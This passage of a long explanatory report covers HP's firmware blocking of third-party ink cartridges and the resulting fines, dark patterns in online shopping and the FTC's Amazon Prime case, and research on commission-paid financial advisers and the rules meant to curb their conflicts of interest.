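3. The owner inserts new cartridges of the same type. The printer rejects them, with a message to remove the cartridge and reinstall it correctly.
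4. The owner puts the old cartridges back, and the printer accepts them again.

HP confirmed that its printers keep using the old cartridges until they are empty. Someone who installs the update in March and runs out of ink in May will therefore probably blame the new cartridges. AGCM concluded that this delay helped mislead customers.

Many customers sent their cartridges back. Prink reported return rates of 5 to 9% for four replacement cartridges before an update in October 2019. The rates reached about 30% the week after its release and more than 100% the week after that. The last figure exaggerates the problem, because Prink had by then stopped selling those cartridges while customers were still returning earlier purchases. But AGCM notes that the number of cartridges returned each week rose more than tenfold within two weeks. Prink had an interest in the case because it sells rival cartridges,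 though it also sold HP's own.

HP printers could also reject HP's own older cartridges. From May 2018, some new printers accepted HP 302 and 304 cartridges only if their expiry date was later than 15 August 2019, even though the model numbers had not changed. HP said the new generation printed better and that it had given shops more than a year to sell the old stock. Some buyers still ended up with genuine HP cartridges that had the right model number but did not work in their printers.

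### What HP told buyers, and when

Few people knew about Dynamic Security before September 2016, even inside HP. The company treated it as highly sensitive and told its wider staff only on 21 September, after press reports of blocked printers. Staff received a list of questions and answers to use only if someone asked. According to one answer, the failure of a refilled cartridge with an HP chip might be a coincidence.

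A week later, HP apologised in *Dedicated to the best printing experience* (2016). "We should have done a better job of communicating," wrote Jon Flaxman, its chief operating officer. HP offered the affected customers an update that removed the feature, but said it would keep using such measures in other printers.

From December 2016, HP put a notice on the boxes of printers with Dynamic Security, warning that cartridges with non-HP chips "may not work" and that those that worked today might not work in the future. The notice was about the size of a playing card and repeated the same text in several languages. AGCM, Italy's competition authority, thought buyers would read it as advice to prefer HP's ink, because HP did not disclose there that it had designed the printer to reject the alternatives.

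HP told owners little about what its updates did, so a customer could call the helpline and still not learn why the printer had stopped. The update screen mentioned better performance but not the cartridges the update would block. HP's telephone staff had a prepared reply for callers who kept asking what a particular update did: "HP does not disclose details about its dynamic security measures."

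### HP's reasons

HP has argued that the chips are a security risk. In January 2024 Enrique Lores, then its chief executive, said on CNBC that a virus could pass from a cartridge to the printer and on to the network. HP had earlier reported that a researcher in its programme for finding flaws had hacked a printer through a cartridge chip. Such an attack is therefore possible in principle, but ArnoldIT's *HP and Dead Printers* (2025) notes that security experts consulted by the technology site Ars Technica doubted HP's claim.

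HP gave AGCM even weaker evidence. The company said it knew of no non-HP chip that had threatened the security of data or networks. The one past attack described in its documents involved Samsung printers in 2013, when refilled cartridges reportedly changed the settings so that the printers would accept only that brand of refill. HP's updates also let a printer keep using an imitation chip for another two months, which would make little sense if the chips were dangerous.

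The argument from quality is stronger. Some cheap cartridges leak or print badly, and counterfeiters sell theirs in copies of HP's packaging, so buyers may blame HP for the results. But people who knowingly buy another brand have made their own choice. According to an internal HP presentation, customers rated the alternatives lower than HP's cartridges but found them "clearly sufficient to meet their needs". HP's printers can already display a warning that the company does not guarantee other makers' cartridges, without preventing anyone from printing.

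HP also says it is defending its patents and other rights against "cloned" chips, and that refilled cartridges with HP's own chips still work. AGCM did not rule on those rights, because its case concerned what HP had told customers. It pointed out, however, that a chip can give the right reply by a method that does not copy HP's invention. Dynamic Security blocks non-HP chips without a court first deciding whether they infringe a patent.

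The subsidy on the printer explains the practice better. In the same CNBC interview, Lores described each printer sold as an investment in the customer, and a bad one if the customer didn't print enough or didn't use HP's supplies. This way of charging is fine if buyers understand it. Someone who prints a few pages a month may even benefit, because heavier users help pay for the printer. If everyone could buy cheap ink, HP might have to charge more for the printer. But in its 2016 apology, HP talked about quality, security and intellectual property and did not mention a subsidy. Customers who did not know they were repaying a subsidy could not compare the deal with a more expensive printer and cheaper ink.

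### What the lawsuits changed

American courts had already dealt with similar disputes over toner, the powder used in laser printers. In 2002 the printer maker Lexmark sued Static Control, which sold chips that let remanufactured cartridges work in Lexmark's machines. Lexmark relied on a law against breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), a federal appeals court rejected the argument, partly because the cartridge check did not really guard the copyrighted software, which anyone who owned the printer could read directly from its memory. Ten years later the Supreme Court also allowed Static Control to sue Lexmark for false advertising, over claims that Static Control's products were illegal.

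In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the Supreme Court held that a company's patent rights over an item end when it sells that item, whatever conditions it attaches to the sale. Lexmark sold some cartridges at a discount to customers who promised to use them once and return them only to Lexmark. Impression Products bought used cartridges that other companies had refilled, and resold them. Under the ruling, Lexmark could not use patent law against Impression Products, though it might still enforce its contracts with the original customers.

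These rulings protected companies that sold compatible chips and refilled cartridges, but they did not require printers to accept those products. So printer makers could still use firmware to block products that the courts had not let them block through copyright and patents.

The cases against HP have mostly produced better warnings, with exceptions for particular printers. The update HP offered in October 2016 removed the block only from printers made before December of that year, and Dynamic Security continued on newer ones. HP paid $1.5 million to settle one American class action, according to *HP Printer Ink Lawsuit Investigation*, a page on a class-action website. The ACCC, Australia's consumer regulator, announced that HP had given it a court-enforceable promise to compensate customers who had been unable to use other ink. HP had sold about 220,000 of the affected models in Australia.

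Italy imposed the largest of these penalties. In *HP fined 10 million Euros for misleading and aggressive commercial practices* (2020), AGCM announced the fine and gave HP 120 days to state the limits on other makers' cartridges clearly on its boxes. The fine was €5 million for each of two breaches, the most Italian law then allowed. AGCM wrote that this was not a deterrent. Italians were spending €300–400 million a year on cartridges for HP printers, most of them HP's own, so the fine was about 3% of a year's sales. A regional court rejected HP's appeal, according to *HP’s Italian Appeal Is Denied*, a trade forum post by jim.

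HP's wording became clearer. Its old notice said that cartridges with non-HP chips might not work, while a later Italian data sheet says that firmware updates "will block" such cartridges that previously worked. Blitz Quotidiano reported that AGCM also persuaded Epson and Lexmark to tell customers about similar limits in their printers. All three companies kept their restrictions but described them better to buyers.

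An American settlement in 2025 went slightly further for a few owners. It ended a case over a November 2020 update that had blocked rival toner. Owners of certain LaserJet models can now remove Dynamic Security or refuse updates that include it. According to TechSpot, HP agreed to pay $725,000 in legal fees and expenses, but the affected customers received no money. RTM World's *HP Escapes Monetary Penalties in Class-Action Settlement* notes that other models stayed under the restriction. Another group of customers sued in 2024 over updates from 2022 and 2023. They argued that HP had agreed in an earlier settlement not to bring Dynamic Security back, then brought it back through automatic updates (IT Brew, 2024).

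### Consumer and repair law in 2026

European consumer law now covers this kind of omission. Since 27 September 2026, EU countries have had to apply Directive 2024/825, which adds to the list of unfair commercial practices. According to Judicium (2026), Italy's version prohibits failing to tell customers about the negative effects of a software update, failing to tell them that a product works less well with other makers' consumables, and falsely claiming that it does. An update screen that promised better performance without mentioning the cartridge block would now be hard to defend, though a company can still impose the block if it describes it clearly.

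Repair law offers printer owners less. The EU's right-to-repair directive, which countries have had to apply since 31 July 2026, restricts the use of software to obstruct repairs, but only for listed products such as washing machines, fridges and phones. Printers are not on the list. In the United States, Oregon and Colorado have limited *parts pairing*, in which a maker's software prevents a device from working properly with a replacement part the maker has not approved. Legislators were mainly thinking of parts like phone screens, and it is doubtful whether the laws treat ink, which owners use up and replace, as a part.

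### Changing a product after the sale

A traveller who dislikes a booking site can use another one for the next trip, but switching printers is harder because the owner has already paid for the machine and perhaps for spare cartridges. A clear warning on the box helps future buyers, but it comes too late for someone whose printer starts rejecting other makers' ink two years after they bought it.

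Owners can try to avoid the change by refusing updates, but they may then miss fixes for security flaws and connection problems (Ortiz, 2026, *Should You Update Your Printer's Firmware?*). HP says that most of its printers can ask before updating, but anyone who joins Instant Ink must accept automatic updates. An owner can also leave a printer offline, which isn't possible with an AI assistant that runs on its maker's computers.

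When another maker's cartridge fails, the owner complains to the shop that sold it, and the shop pays for the refund while HP may gain a sale. After an update, for example, Prink sometimes replaced its own cartridges with HP's. Much of the harm that customers notice therefore falls on HP's rivals instead of HP, which keeps λ low.

AGCM also found that the printers recorded which brand of cartridge people used and sent the data to HP, which did not make this clear to customers. In quarterly presentations, HP sorted customers into groups such as "loyal" and "disloyal" and proposed ways to win back the disloyal ones, such as discounts and new printers. According to AGCM, HP also used the cartridge records stored in printers to refuse warranty repairs. HP denied this and said it refused only when another maker's cartridge had caused the fault. It also said that, unless customers had agreed otherwise,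 it kept the data it collected separate from the printers' serial numbers.

AGCM thought HP should have explained what each update that extended the restrictions would do, then asked for explicit consent to it. That would have let people keep a printer working as it did when they bought it. For the choice to be fair, HP would also have had to offer the security fixes separately, so that owners did not have to give up cheaper ink to get them.

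## Dark patterns in subscriptions and online shops

HP's update screen, which did not mention the cartridge block, was a *dark pattern*, an interface designed to get people to do things they would not have chosen if they had clearly understood the options. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010, mostly for tricks he had seen on shopping and travel websites. A shop can create one by moving a button or rewording a link, which is much cheaper than putting a chip in every ink cartridge.

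### Five common techniques

Mathur, Acar and colleagues collected screenshots from thousands of online shops for *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019). All the examples here come from that collection, though the shops may have changed their pages since.

*Obstruction* makes an action harder than it needs to be. Sportsman's Guide, an outdoor shop, sold annual "buyer's club" memberships online. Customers joined believing they could cancel at any time, but only the terms of service, in a separate PDF file, said that they had to phone customer service to cancel.

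*Hidden costs* appear when the customer has almost finished. On ProFlowers, people chose a bouquet and went through the checkout, then found a $2.99 "Care & Handling" charge at the last step. By then, many would rather pay than start again at another florist.

*False urgency* is pressure to buy before a made-up deadline. The clothing site JustFab showed an offer with a 60-minute countdown, but the offer was still available when the countdown ended.

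*Preselected options* rely on people not changing the default. Avas Flowers added a $3.99 greeting card to the basket even when the customer had asked for no card. 1-800-Flowers selected its largest bouquet by default, which also made the cheaper ones look small.

*Nagging* means asking again after the customer has shown no interest. On Fashion World, customers who added a product to the cart had to close pop-ups promoting "hot sellers", deals and bundles before continuing.

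### How common they are

Mathur and colleagues wrote a program that visited about 53,000 product pages on 11,286 English-language shopping sites, picked options such as size and colour, added products to the cart and tried to reach the checkout. The researchers then used software to group similar pieces of text from the sites, and searched the groups for dark patterns. They found 1,818 instances on 1,254 sites, about one in nine. Popular sites were more likely to have them.

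| Category | Typical example | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | "Only 3 left in stock" | 679 |
| Urgency | A countdown to the end of a sale | 481 |
| Social proof | "35 people added this item to cart" | 325 |
| Misdirection | A refusal worded "No thanks, I hate saving money" | 270 |
| Obstruction | Joining online but cancelling by phone | 31 |
| Sneaking | Hidden charges, or a product the customer didn't add | 26 |
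| Forced action | Having to accept marketing emails to continue | 6 |

These counts are weak evidence of which techniques cost people the most money. The program never bought anything, so it could not try to cancel a subscription, and it missed designs that worked through colour or layout instead of words. Some of the messages it counted may also have been true, such as a shop's claim to have three pairs of boots left. To check, the researchers revisited sites whose messages changed, once every four hours for five days. They found that 157 of the 393 countdown timers were false, but could show this for only 17 of the 632 low-stock messages. In all, they found clear deception on 183 of the 1,254 sites with some kind of dark pattern.

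### How much they change what people buy

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, measured the effect of dark patterns on nearly 2,000 American adults who thought they were taking a survey about privacy. Near the end, participants learned that they would be enrolled in an identity-theft protection plan unless they declined. The plan was free for six months and then cost $2.99 or $8.99 a month. Participants believed their own money was at stake, but the researchers never charged anyone and explained the deception afterwards.

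The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions:

- The control version offered a plain choice between accepting and declining. 11.3% accepted.
- The mild version preselected "Accept and continue (recommended)". To refuse, people had to click "Other options" and then state that they did not want to protect their data. 25.8% accepted.
- The aggressive version added screens about identity theft, each with a ten-second wait, and a confusing final question about whether people were sure they wanted to decline. 41.9% accepted.

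When the researchers used dark patterns, the price did not noticeably affect how many people signed up. This makes the techniques more worrying, because a company could raise the price without losing the customers it had confused.

The aggressive version annoyed people, but the mild one more than doubled sign-ups without a similar backlash. In terms of the steering condition, harsher designs bring in more money but also raise λ, the cost to the company of each dollar of harm to its users. A careful company might therefore prefer the mild design. The mild version, which was less likely to provoke complaints, was significantly more likely to work on people with less education than on better-educated people.

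In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested the techniques separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best, while messages telling people to act now had no effect. That is surprising, since urgency and scarcity made up nearly two-thirds of the patterns found in the crawl of shopping sites. Perhaps people don't believe that an online service will run out. By contrast, *Dark patterns in online shopping* found that every pattern it tested made people more inclined to buy on impulse, though its participants were imagining a purchase.

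### Amazon Prime

In June 2023, the FTC sued Amazon over Prime, a subscription that includes fast delivery and video and cost Americans $14.99 a month at the time. The agency accused Amazon of signing people up without their consent and making it hard for them to cancel.

Amazon offered customers Prime while they were paying for something else. They could accept by clicking a button, but to refuse they sometimes had to find a less noticeable text link. One way of declining was labelled "No, I don't want Free Shipping", according to TheWrap's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Allegations*. The FTC also said that in some cases the button to complete a purchase signed the customer up for Prime without making this clear.

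Joining took one or two clicks. Amazon's staff called the online cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War, and the FTC counted four pages, six clicks and fifteen options in it. *FTC Slams Amazon with Lawsuit Over Prime Subscriptions* describes the route:

1. The member searches through menus for a button labelled "End Membership".
2. The button opens the Iliad pages instead of ending the membership.
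3. These pages advertise Prime, list the services the member has used, and offer discounts or a switch between monthly and annual payment.
4. The member has to get past all of this to cancel.

Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime* cites internal documents, obtained by Insider, showing that cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced its Iliad cancellation process. Some members may have chosen to stay for a discount, so the figure doesn't measure how many Amazon trapped. Amazon called the FTC's claims false.

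Amazon's internal documents made that denial harder to believe. According to the FTC, staff wrote that leading people into unwanted subscriptions was "an unspoken cancer". The Verge Today's *Amazon prime ftc dark patterns lawsuit* quotes a company newsletter in the FTC's amended complaint: "The issue of accidental Prime-sign ups is well documented." The FTC also alleged that Neil Lindsay, one of the executives it sued, was "okay" with the designs because he thought people who joined unknowingly would see how good Prime was and stay.

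Days before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. The trial began on 22 September 2025, and Amazon settled on the fourth day. Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) lists a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion for customers. Two executives paid nothing but had to follow the order for three years. Neither they nor Amazon admitted guilt, according to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025), and because the case settled, no jury decided what managers had intended.

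Amazon also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime, state the price and renewal terms during sign-up, and let people cancel the same way they joined. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion Over Prime Subscriptions* reports that the settlement lasts ten years.

Some Amazon Prime customers received automatic refunds of up to $51, and more than 30 million others could file claims, according to Fox 13 News' *Amazon to pay $2.5B for tricking customers into Prime memberships, FTC alleges*. At $14.99 a month, $51 covers less than four months of membership. Someone who paid for an unused membership for two years would have lost about $360.

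Companies have an unusually strong incentive to sell unwanted subscriptions. If a member never uses Prime, nearly all of the $14.99 they pay each month is profit for Amazon. Under the steering condition, signing up such a person is profitable unless each dollar of harm costs Amazon about a dollar. Refunds alone would make it unprofitable only if almost everyone got almost all their money back, so the separate penalty matters.

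### How a sign-up target produces a dark pattern

A/B tests can lead a company to a misleading page without anyone planning to mislead. Suppose a shop shows half its customers two equal buttons and the other half a large "join" button with a small link for refusing. If 5% of the first group join and 6% of the second, the shop keeps the second design, even if many of the extra members missed the link. If the team repeats this every month and keeps the better-performing design each time, the page may end up far more misleading than anything its designers would have proposed at the start.

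Amazon's case was less innocent, because staff knew about the accidental sign-ups, but it shows how the same target can keep a company from fixing the problem. At one meeting, staff discussed replacing the link for declining Prime with a button that customers were less likely to overlook. Value Added Resource's *FTC Takes Aim At Amazon Prime Subscription & Cancellation Practices* quotes the FTC's allegation that an executive, Russell Grandinetti, vetoed changes that would reduce enrolment and told staff to improve the page only "while not hurting signups". (The settlement dismissed him from the case.) A change that stops people joining by accident will lower sign-ups unless it attracts as many willing members, so the condition ruled out most of the changes that would have worked.

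In its A/B tests, Amazon could have subtracted barely used memberships from the sign-ups. The settlement used a similar measure, giving automatic refunds to people who had joined through certain pages and then used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12 months. Amazon could also have asked a sample of new members whether they had meant to join. These measures take longer than counting clicks, and some designs that increased sign-ups would no longer count as successful.

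Small shops can also buy dark patterns ready-made. Mathur and colleagues found 22 companies supplying messages about other customers' activity, such as "Abigail from Michigan just bought a new stereo system". One supplier had a page titled "Fake it till you make it" about creating fake orders. A shop owner who installs such a tool because it raises sales may not know or ask whether the customers in the messages are real.

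### Persuasion or manipulation

Shops have always tried to persuade people, and critics of regulation can fairly ask where manipulation begins. A cancellation page that offers half price for three months is an obstacle for some members, but others welcome the discount. A countdown to the last order for next-day delivery creates urgency, but the deadline is real. Specialists do not agree on a boundary. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar, 2021) reviewed 20 academic papers along with laws and regulatory documents, and found that they shared no single definition.

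Many cases, however, don't depend on the boundary. A timer that restarts when it reaches zero is a false statement, and a greeting card added to an order after the customer refused it is an unauthorised charge. For less obvious cases, a regulator can compare two paths through the same service without having to decide whether a discount offer is manipulative. If joining takes two clicks and leaving takes six, the company can build a two-click process and has chosen not to use one for leaving.

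A company can also run an experiment like Luguri and Strahilevitz's, in which a plain version shows how many people want the product when nobody pushes them. But a plain page may put off people who would have been happy with the service. Asking customers a month later whether they would make the same choice would help, as long as they know they are paying.

Goodwin notes that, before the trial, the court rejected Amazon's argument that the law it was accused of breaking was unconstitutionally vague. Some cases are unclear, but a company whose staff describe accidental sign-ups as a well-documented problem has had fair warning.

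### Lawsuits, cancellation rules and the Digital Fairness Act

The 2010 American law in the Prime case covers negative option billing, meaning sales terms that treat a customer's silence as consent to a charge (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining negative option billing*). Online sellers must disclose the terms, get informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The law leaves courts to decide what counts as "simple" for each company.

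Enforcement was slow. EPIC, a privacy group, and its partners had highlighted these designs more than four years before the settlement, according to its *FTC Settles With Amazon Over Manipulative Subscription Practices* (2025). The approaching lawsuit did have some effect, because Amazon simplified cancellation for at least some subscribers shortly before the FTC filed it. Even then, the FTC counted five clicks on a computer and six on a phone, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Used Dark Patterns*. Amazon clearly knew how to build a shorter process, because in July 2022, after complaints from consumer groups, it had agreed to let European members cancel in two clicks. Americans were still going through Iliad months later.

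In late 2024 the FTC adopted a "click to cancel" rule that would have required companies to make canceling as easy as signing up. Industry groups sued, and a federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025, shortly before its main provisions took effect. *NYC Passes Click To Cancel Rules As Lina Khan Lives On* (Bode, 2026) presents the decision as part of a political campaign to weaken regulators. The court ruled on procedural grounds, saying the FTC had skipped a required early analysis of the rule's costs and alternatives. The decision therefore didn't prevent the agency from trying again, or states and cities from adopting similar rules.

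California requires companies to let people cancel through the same channel they used to sign up. Since 1 October 2026, New York City has required cancelling to be as easy as joining, as Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett (2026) report in *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*. Such laws may help people elsewhere if companies prefer to keep one cancellation page nationwide. But a company can check a customer's address and offer easy cancellation only where the law requires it.

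The EU's Digital Services Act bans manipulative interfaces, but only on online platforms, and it exempts practices that older consumer law covers. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would extend the ban to every trader with an online interface. The Commission could add practices to a blacklist without a new law (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The list would begin with ten practices, including false low-stock claims, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

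Nordqvist (2026) writes in *EU proposal would require consent before a free trial* that the proposal would also require companies to remind customers before a free subscription trial ends and get their active acceptance before charging them. Customers who forgot about a trial would lose access rather than be charged. Companies would also have to let customers cancel online in a few clicks.

In large cross-border cases, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For Amazon, which had sales of $638 billion in 2024, the maximum would be about $38 billion, or fifteen times the American settlement. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and the fine for Google's search results was 0.13% of turnover. The Commission's proposals would save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year by its own forecast, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns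 and addictive digital designs* (2026).

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the member states can still change the text, and companies would then have 12 months to comply. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the expandable blacklist but want the Commission to be able to update the rules for offline selling too. They leave open whether the proposal would adequately protect people who use AI agents, which may buy things without showing their users a checkout page.

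## Financial advisers paid by commission

Companies use dark patterns on customers who choose for themselves. With pensions and investments, where mistakes are expensive and take years to show, many people ask an adviser instead. But the company whose product the adviser recommends may pay the adviser a commission. Economists have studied this conflict of interest for decades and measured both the harm it does and the effect of several remedies.

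### How the commission reaches the adviser

Suppose a client puts $100,000 into an annuity, a contract in which an insurance company takes a sum now and pays it back later, often as retirement income. The client pays the adviser nothing directly, and the full $100,000 appears in the client's account on the first day. The insurer pays the adviser perhaps $6,000 and recovers it over the following years through the annuity's annual charges. If the client withdraws the money early, the insurer deducts a *surrender charge* to cover the part of the commission it has not yet recovered.

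Investment funds have often paid advisers over time, through *trail commission*. The fund takes an annual percentage of the client's money and passes part of it to the adviser for as long as the client stays invested. Because the fund deducts its charges before reporting returns, the client sees a slightly lower return and no bill for advice.

Commissions do harm mainly when some products pay more than others. In *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, Egan, Ge and Tang (2022) examined American variable annuities, whose value depends on the investments inside them. They found that insurers typically pay brokers more for selling the more expensive ones. In a working paper from the same project, Egan and colleagues reported commissions ranging from zero to more than 10% of the client's payment. Customers later complained more about the annuities that paid brokers the most.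 Sales were about four times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to investors'.

That doesn't mean four in five clients bought the wrong annuity. But a broker earns $5,000 more for selling a $100,000 annuity with a 7% commission than one with a 2% commission, and the client may not notice the higher charges for a decade.

### Undercover clients in Boston

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, trained people to pose as ordinary savers and sent them on nearly 300 visits to financial advisers in the Boston area. Each person brought a portfolio designed by the researchers. Some were return-chasing portfolios, with a lot of money in an industry that had recently done well. Others held a large amount of shares in the saver's employer, so the saver could lose both job and savings if the company went bankrupt. A third group held low-fee index funds,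 which track the market and spread the risk widely.

The advisers mostly encouraged savers who were chasing returns to continue. They also pushed actively managed funds, in which a manager picks the investments and charges more for it, even to savers who already had a low-fee, well-diversified portfolio. They encouraged active funds in about half the visits and index funds in fewer than one in ten. An adviser who wanted to earn more would give this advice, because index funds generate few fees and clients who chase returns keep trading. An adviser who wanted to correct mistakes would have warned the savers who were chasing returns and left the index funds alone. For someone with $100,000, moving from a fund that charges 0.2% a year to one that charges 1.2% costs an extra $1,000 a year.

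The study recorded only what advisers said at a first meeting, and the pretend clients never invested, so it can't show how much money real clients lost. It also can't show whether the advisers knew their advice was poor. Juhani Linnainmaa, Brian Melzer and Alessandro Previtero later examined the personal investments of thousands of Canadian advisers and found that they chased returns and bought expensive active funds with their own money too. Many continued after leaving the industry, when they no longer had clients to impress. An adviser who believes in these strategies could pass a test of honesty and still give costly advice.

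Commissions can harm clients even when advisers are sincere. A firm that earns its money from commissions has an incentive to hire people who believe in expensive funds and to train its other advisers to believe in them. Clients also can't rely on competition to remove bad advisers. In a statement to Congress, Schoar warned that honest advisers may struggle to compete for poorly informed customers, because less scrupulous advisers can attract those customers with exaggerated claims.

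### Life insurance agents in India

It is sometimes hard to say which fund suits a client, so Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, studied a product that was worse than an alternative for everyone. They did the fieldwork in Chennai in 2010 and 2011, according to J-PAL, a research network that runs experiments on poverty (*Bad Advice*).

The product was whole life insurance, which combines cover against death with savings. Term insurance provides only the cover, for a fixed number of years, and costs far less. If a whole life policy costs 25,000 rupees a year and a term policy with the same cover costs 3,000, a customer can buy the term policy and put the other 22,000 in a savings account. At Indian prices, this gave people the same protection and more savings, so economists call the whole life policy *strictly dominated*. Agents earned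 a much larger commission on whole life policies than on term policies.

The researchers sent trained visitors to ask agents for advice, and varied what the visitors said they needed and already believed. Agents overwhelmingly recommended the dominated product. They also tended to agree with whatever the visitor believed, even when it was wrong. An agent who corrects a customer risks losing the sale to one who doesn't, so commission gave agents a reason to flatter. Agents also seemed to aim for the highest premium the customer would pay rather than the amount of cover the family needed.

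On 1 July 2010, during the fieldwork, India's insurance regulator began requiring agents to disclose their commissions on equity-linked life insurance, which invests part of the premium in shares (Plausibly Exogenous newsletter, *Insurance Agents*, 2025). A draft of the study, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013), reports that agents then recommended other products with high commissions that they didn't have to disclose.

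The result is discouraging for disclosure rules that cover one product at a time. But the agents must have expected disclosure to reduce their sales, or they would have had no reason to change their recommendations. That suggests a rule covering every product might have had some effect.

### What happens when advisers disclose a conflict

Disclosure is popular with regulators because it is cheap and leaves everyone free to choose. It works only if clients correct for advisers' bias by the right amount and advisers don't become more biased in response. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested both conditions with university students and jars of coins.

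Half the students played clients. They saw each jar briefly from a distance, estimated how much money it held, and earned more for being accurate. The other half played advisers, who could study the jar up close and then sent the client a suggested figure. The researchers varied how they paid the advisers and whether the clients knew about it. The averages, to the nearest dollar, were:

| How the adviser earned money | Adviser's suggestion | Client's estimate |
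|---|---|---|
| When the client was accurate | $16 | $14 |
| When the client guessed high, without the client knowing | $20 | $17 |
| When the client guessed high, and the client knew | $24 | $18 |

Clients who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less. They took about $6 off the suggestion, compared with $3 when they did not know about it. But advisers raised their suggestions by $4 when the conflict was disclosed, which was more than the extra discount, so they made more money and their clients made less.

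Cain and colleagues offered two reasons why advisers gave more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest. Advisers who expect clients to discount their advice may exaggerate it to compensate, and people who have given fair warning may feel freer to act in their own interest, an effect called *moral licensing*. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found support for both explanations in follow-up experiments. It also found that clients discounted biased advice better when they saw it beside unbiased advice. Providing that comparison is much more useful to someone buying a pension than disclosing a commission, but it is also more expensive.

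Face-to-face advice can also be hard to refuse. In 2013, Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain reported that people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

An adviser in a laboratory meets a client once and has no licence or reputation to lose, so λ, the cost to the adviser of each dollar of harm to the client, is close to zero. Some researchers have found that disclosure does less damage, or even helps, when clients receive feedback or advisers face penalties. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used the coin jars again but made advisers care about their reputations. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can worsen advice, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for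 clients.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear the adviser is lying on purpose. Real bias is usually less obvious, sometimes even to the adviser. A doctor who takes money from a drug company may sincerely prefer its drug, and a patient who reads about the payment still doesn't know how much to discount the doctor's advice.

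Having to disclose a conflict of interest may also discourage advisers from accepting it in the first place. In 2014 Sah and Loewenstein gave advisers the chance to refuse a conflict, and more of them refused when they would otherwise have had to disclose it. Advisers in the coin-jar experiment had no such choice, because the researchers imposed the conflict. Disclosure therefore seems most promising where advisers can easily give up the payment, and least promising where the payment supports the whole business.

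### Britain bans commission on investment advice

From 31 December 2012, Britain stopped investment companies from paying advisers commission on new investments recommended to ordinary savers. Clients now agree a fee with their adviser and may let the adviser take it out of the investment, but the adviser no longer earns more for recommending one company's product over another's. In the steering condition, the ban aimed to reduce the extra commission on the left side to zero. It did not cover mortgages or simple life insurance, and advisers could keep receiving trail commission on many older investments for a time.

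The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which took over as regulator a few months later, commissioned an evaluation from the consultancy Europe Economics. Its 2014 report found that sales of products that used to pay high commissions had fallen, while sales of those that had paid little or nothing had risen, as one would expect if commission had been influencing the advice. Product charges fell by at least the amount of the old commissions. Clients saved less than this, because they now paid for advice separately and some advisers had raised their fees.

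Critics said, with some justification, that the ban would leave poorer people without advice. A 3% commission brought in $3,000 from a client with $100,000 but only $300 from one with $10,000, even if both needed the same seven hours of work, so richer clients in effect subsidised poorer ones. At £150 an hour, a typical British rate, seven hours cost £1,050. Few people would pay more than a tenth of a £10,000 investment for advice, and few advisers would suggest that they do.

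The number of advisers fell from about 40,000 at the end of 2011 to about 31,000 a year later, and several large banks stopped advising customers with modest savings. A review by the Treasury and the FCA in 2016 reported that 32% of advice firms asked new clients for a portfolio of more than £100,000, up from 13% in 2013. But the FCA's next evaluation, in 2020, found that the share of adults who had received financial advice in the previous year had grown from 6% in 2017 to 8%. Most people with savings to invest still had no adviser.

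The ban probably did not cause all of this. The same reforms made advisers pass harder exams, and some older advisers retired instead. Banks had other reasons to leave, including recent fines for misselling. It is also unclear what poorer clients lost. A saver whose bank adviser used to recommend a high-commission bond may be better off with a savings account and no adviser, while someone who never starts a pension because nobody suggested it is clearly worse off. The evaluations counted advisers, clients and charges, so they can't distinguish between these two cases.

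### A legal duty to put the client first

A *fiduciary duty* is a legal duty to put another person's interests first within a defined relationship. Advisers with this duty can still legally take commission, but a client who receives bad advice has better grounds to sue, which raises λ. American law has long imposed this duty on registered investment advisers. Brokers, who earn their money by selling, traditionally had a weaker duty to recommend something suitable, though courts in some states hold them to the fiduciary standard too.

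Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025), in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, used these differences between states to measure the effect of fiduciary duty. They had records of individual deferred annuity sales, which came from one large, unnamed company, according to the trade newspaper Investment Executive. Because people in one state may be richer or more cautious than those in another, the economists compared nearby places on either side of a state border. They also used registered advisers, who owe the duty in every state, as a check on other differences.

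The duty raised clients' risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points a year. On $100,000 invested for 20 years, that is the difference between about $219,000 at 4% and $230,000 at 4.25%. The duty also reduced the entry of affected firms by 16%.

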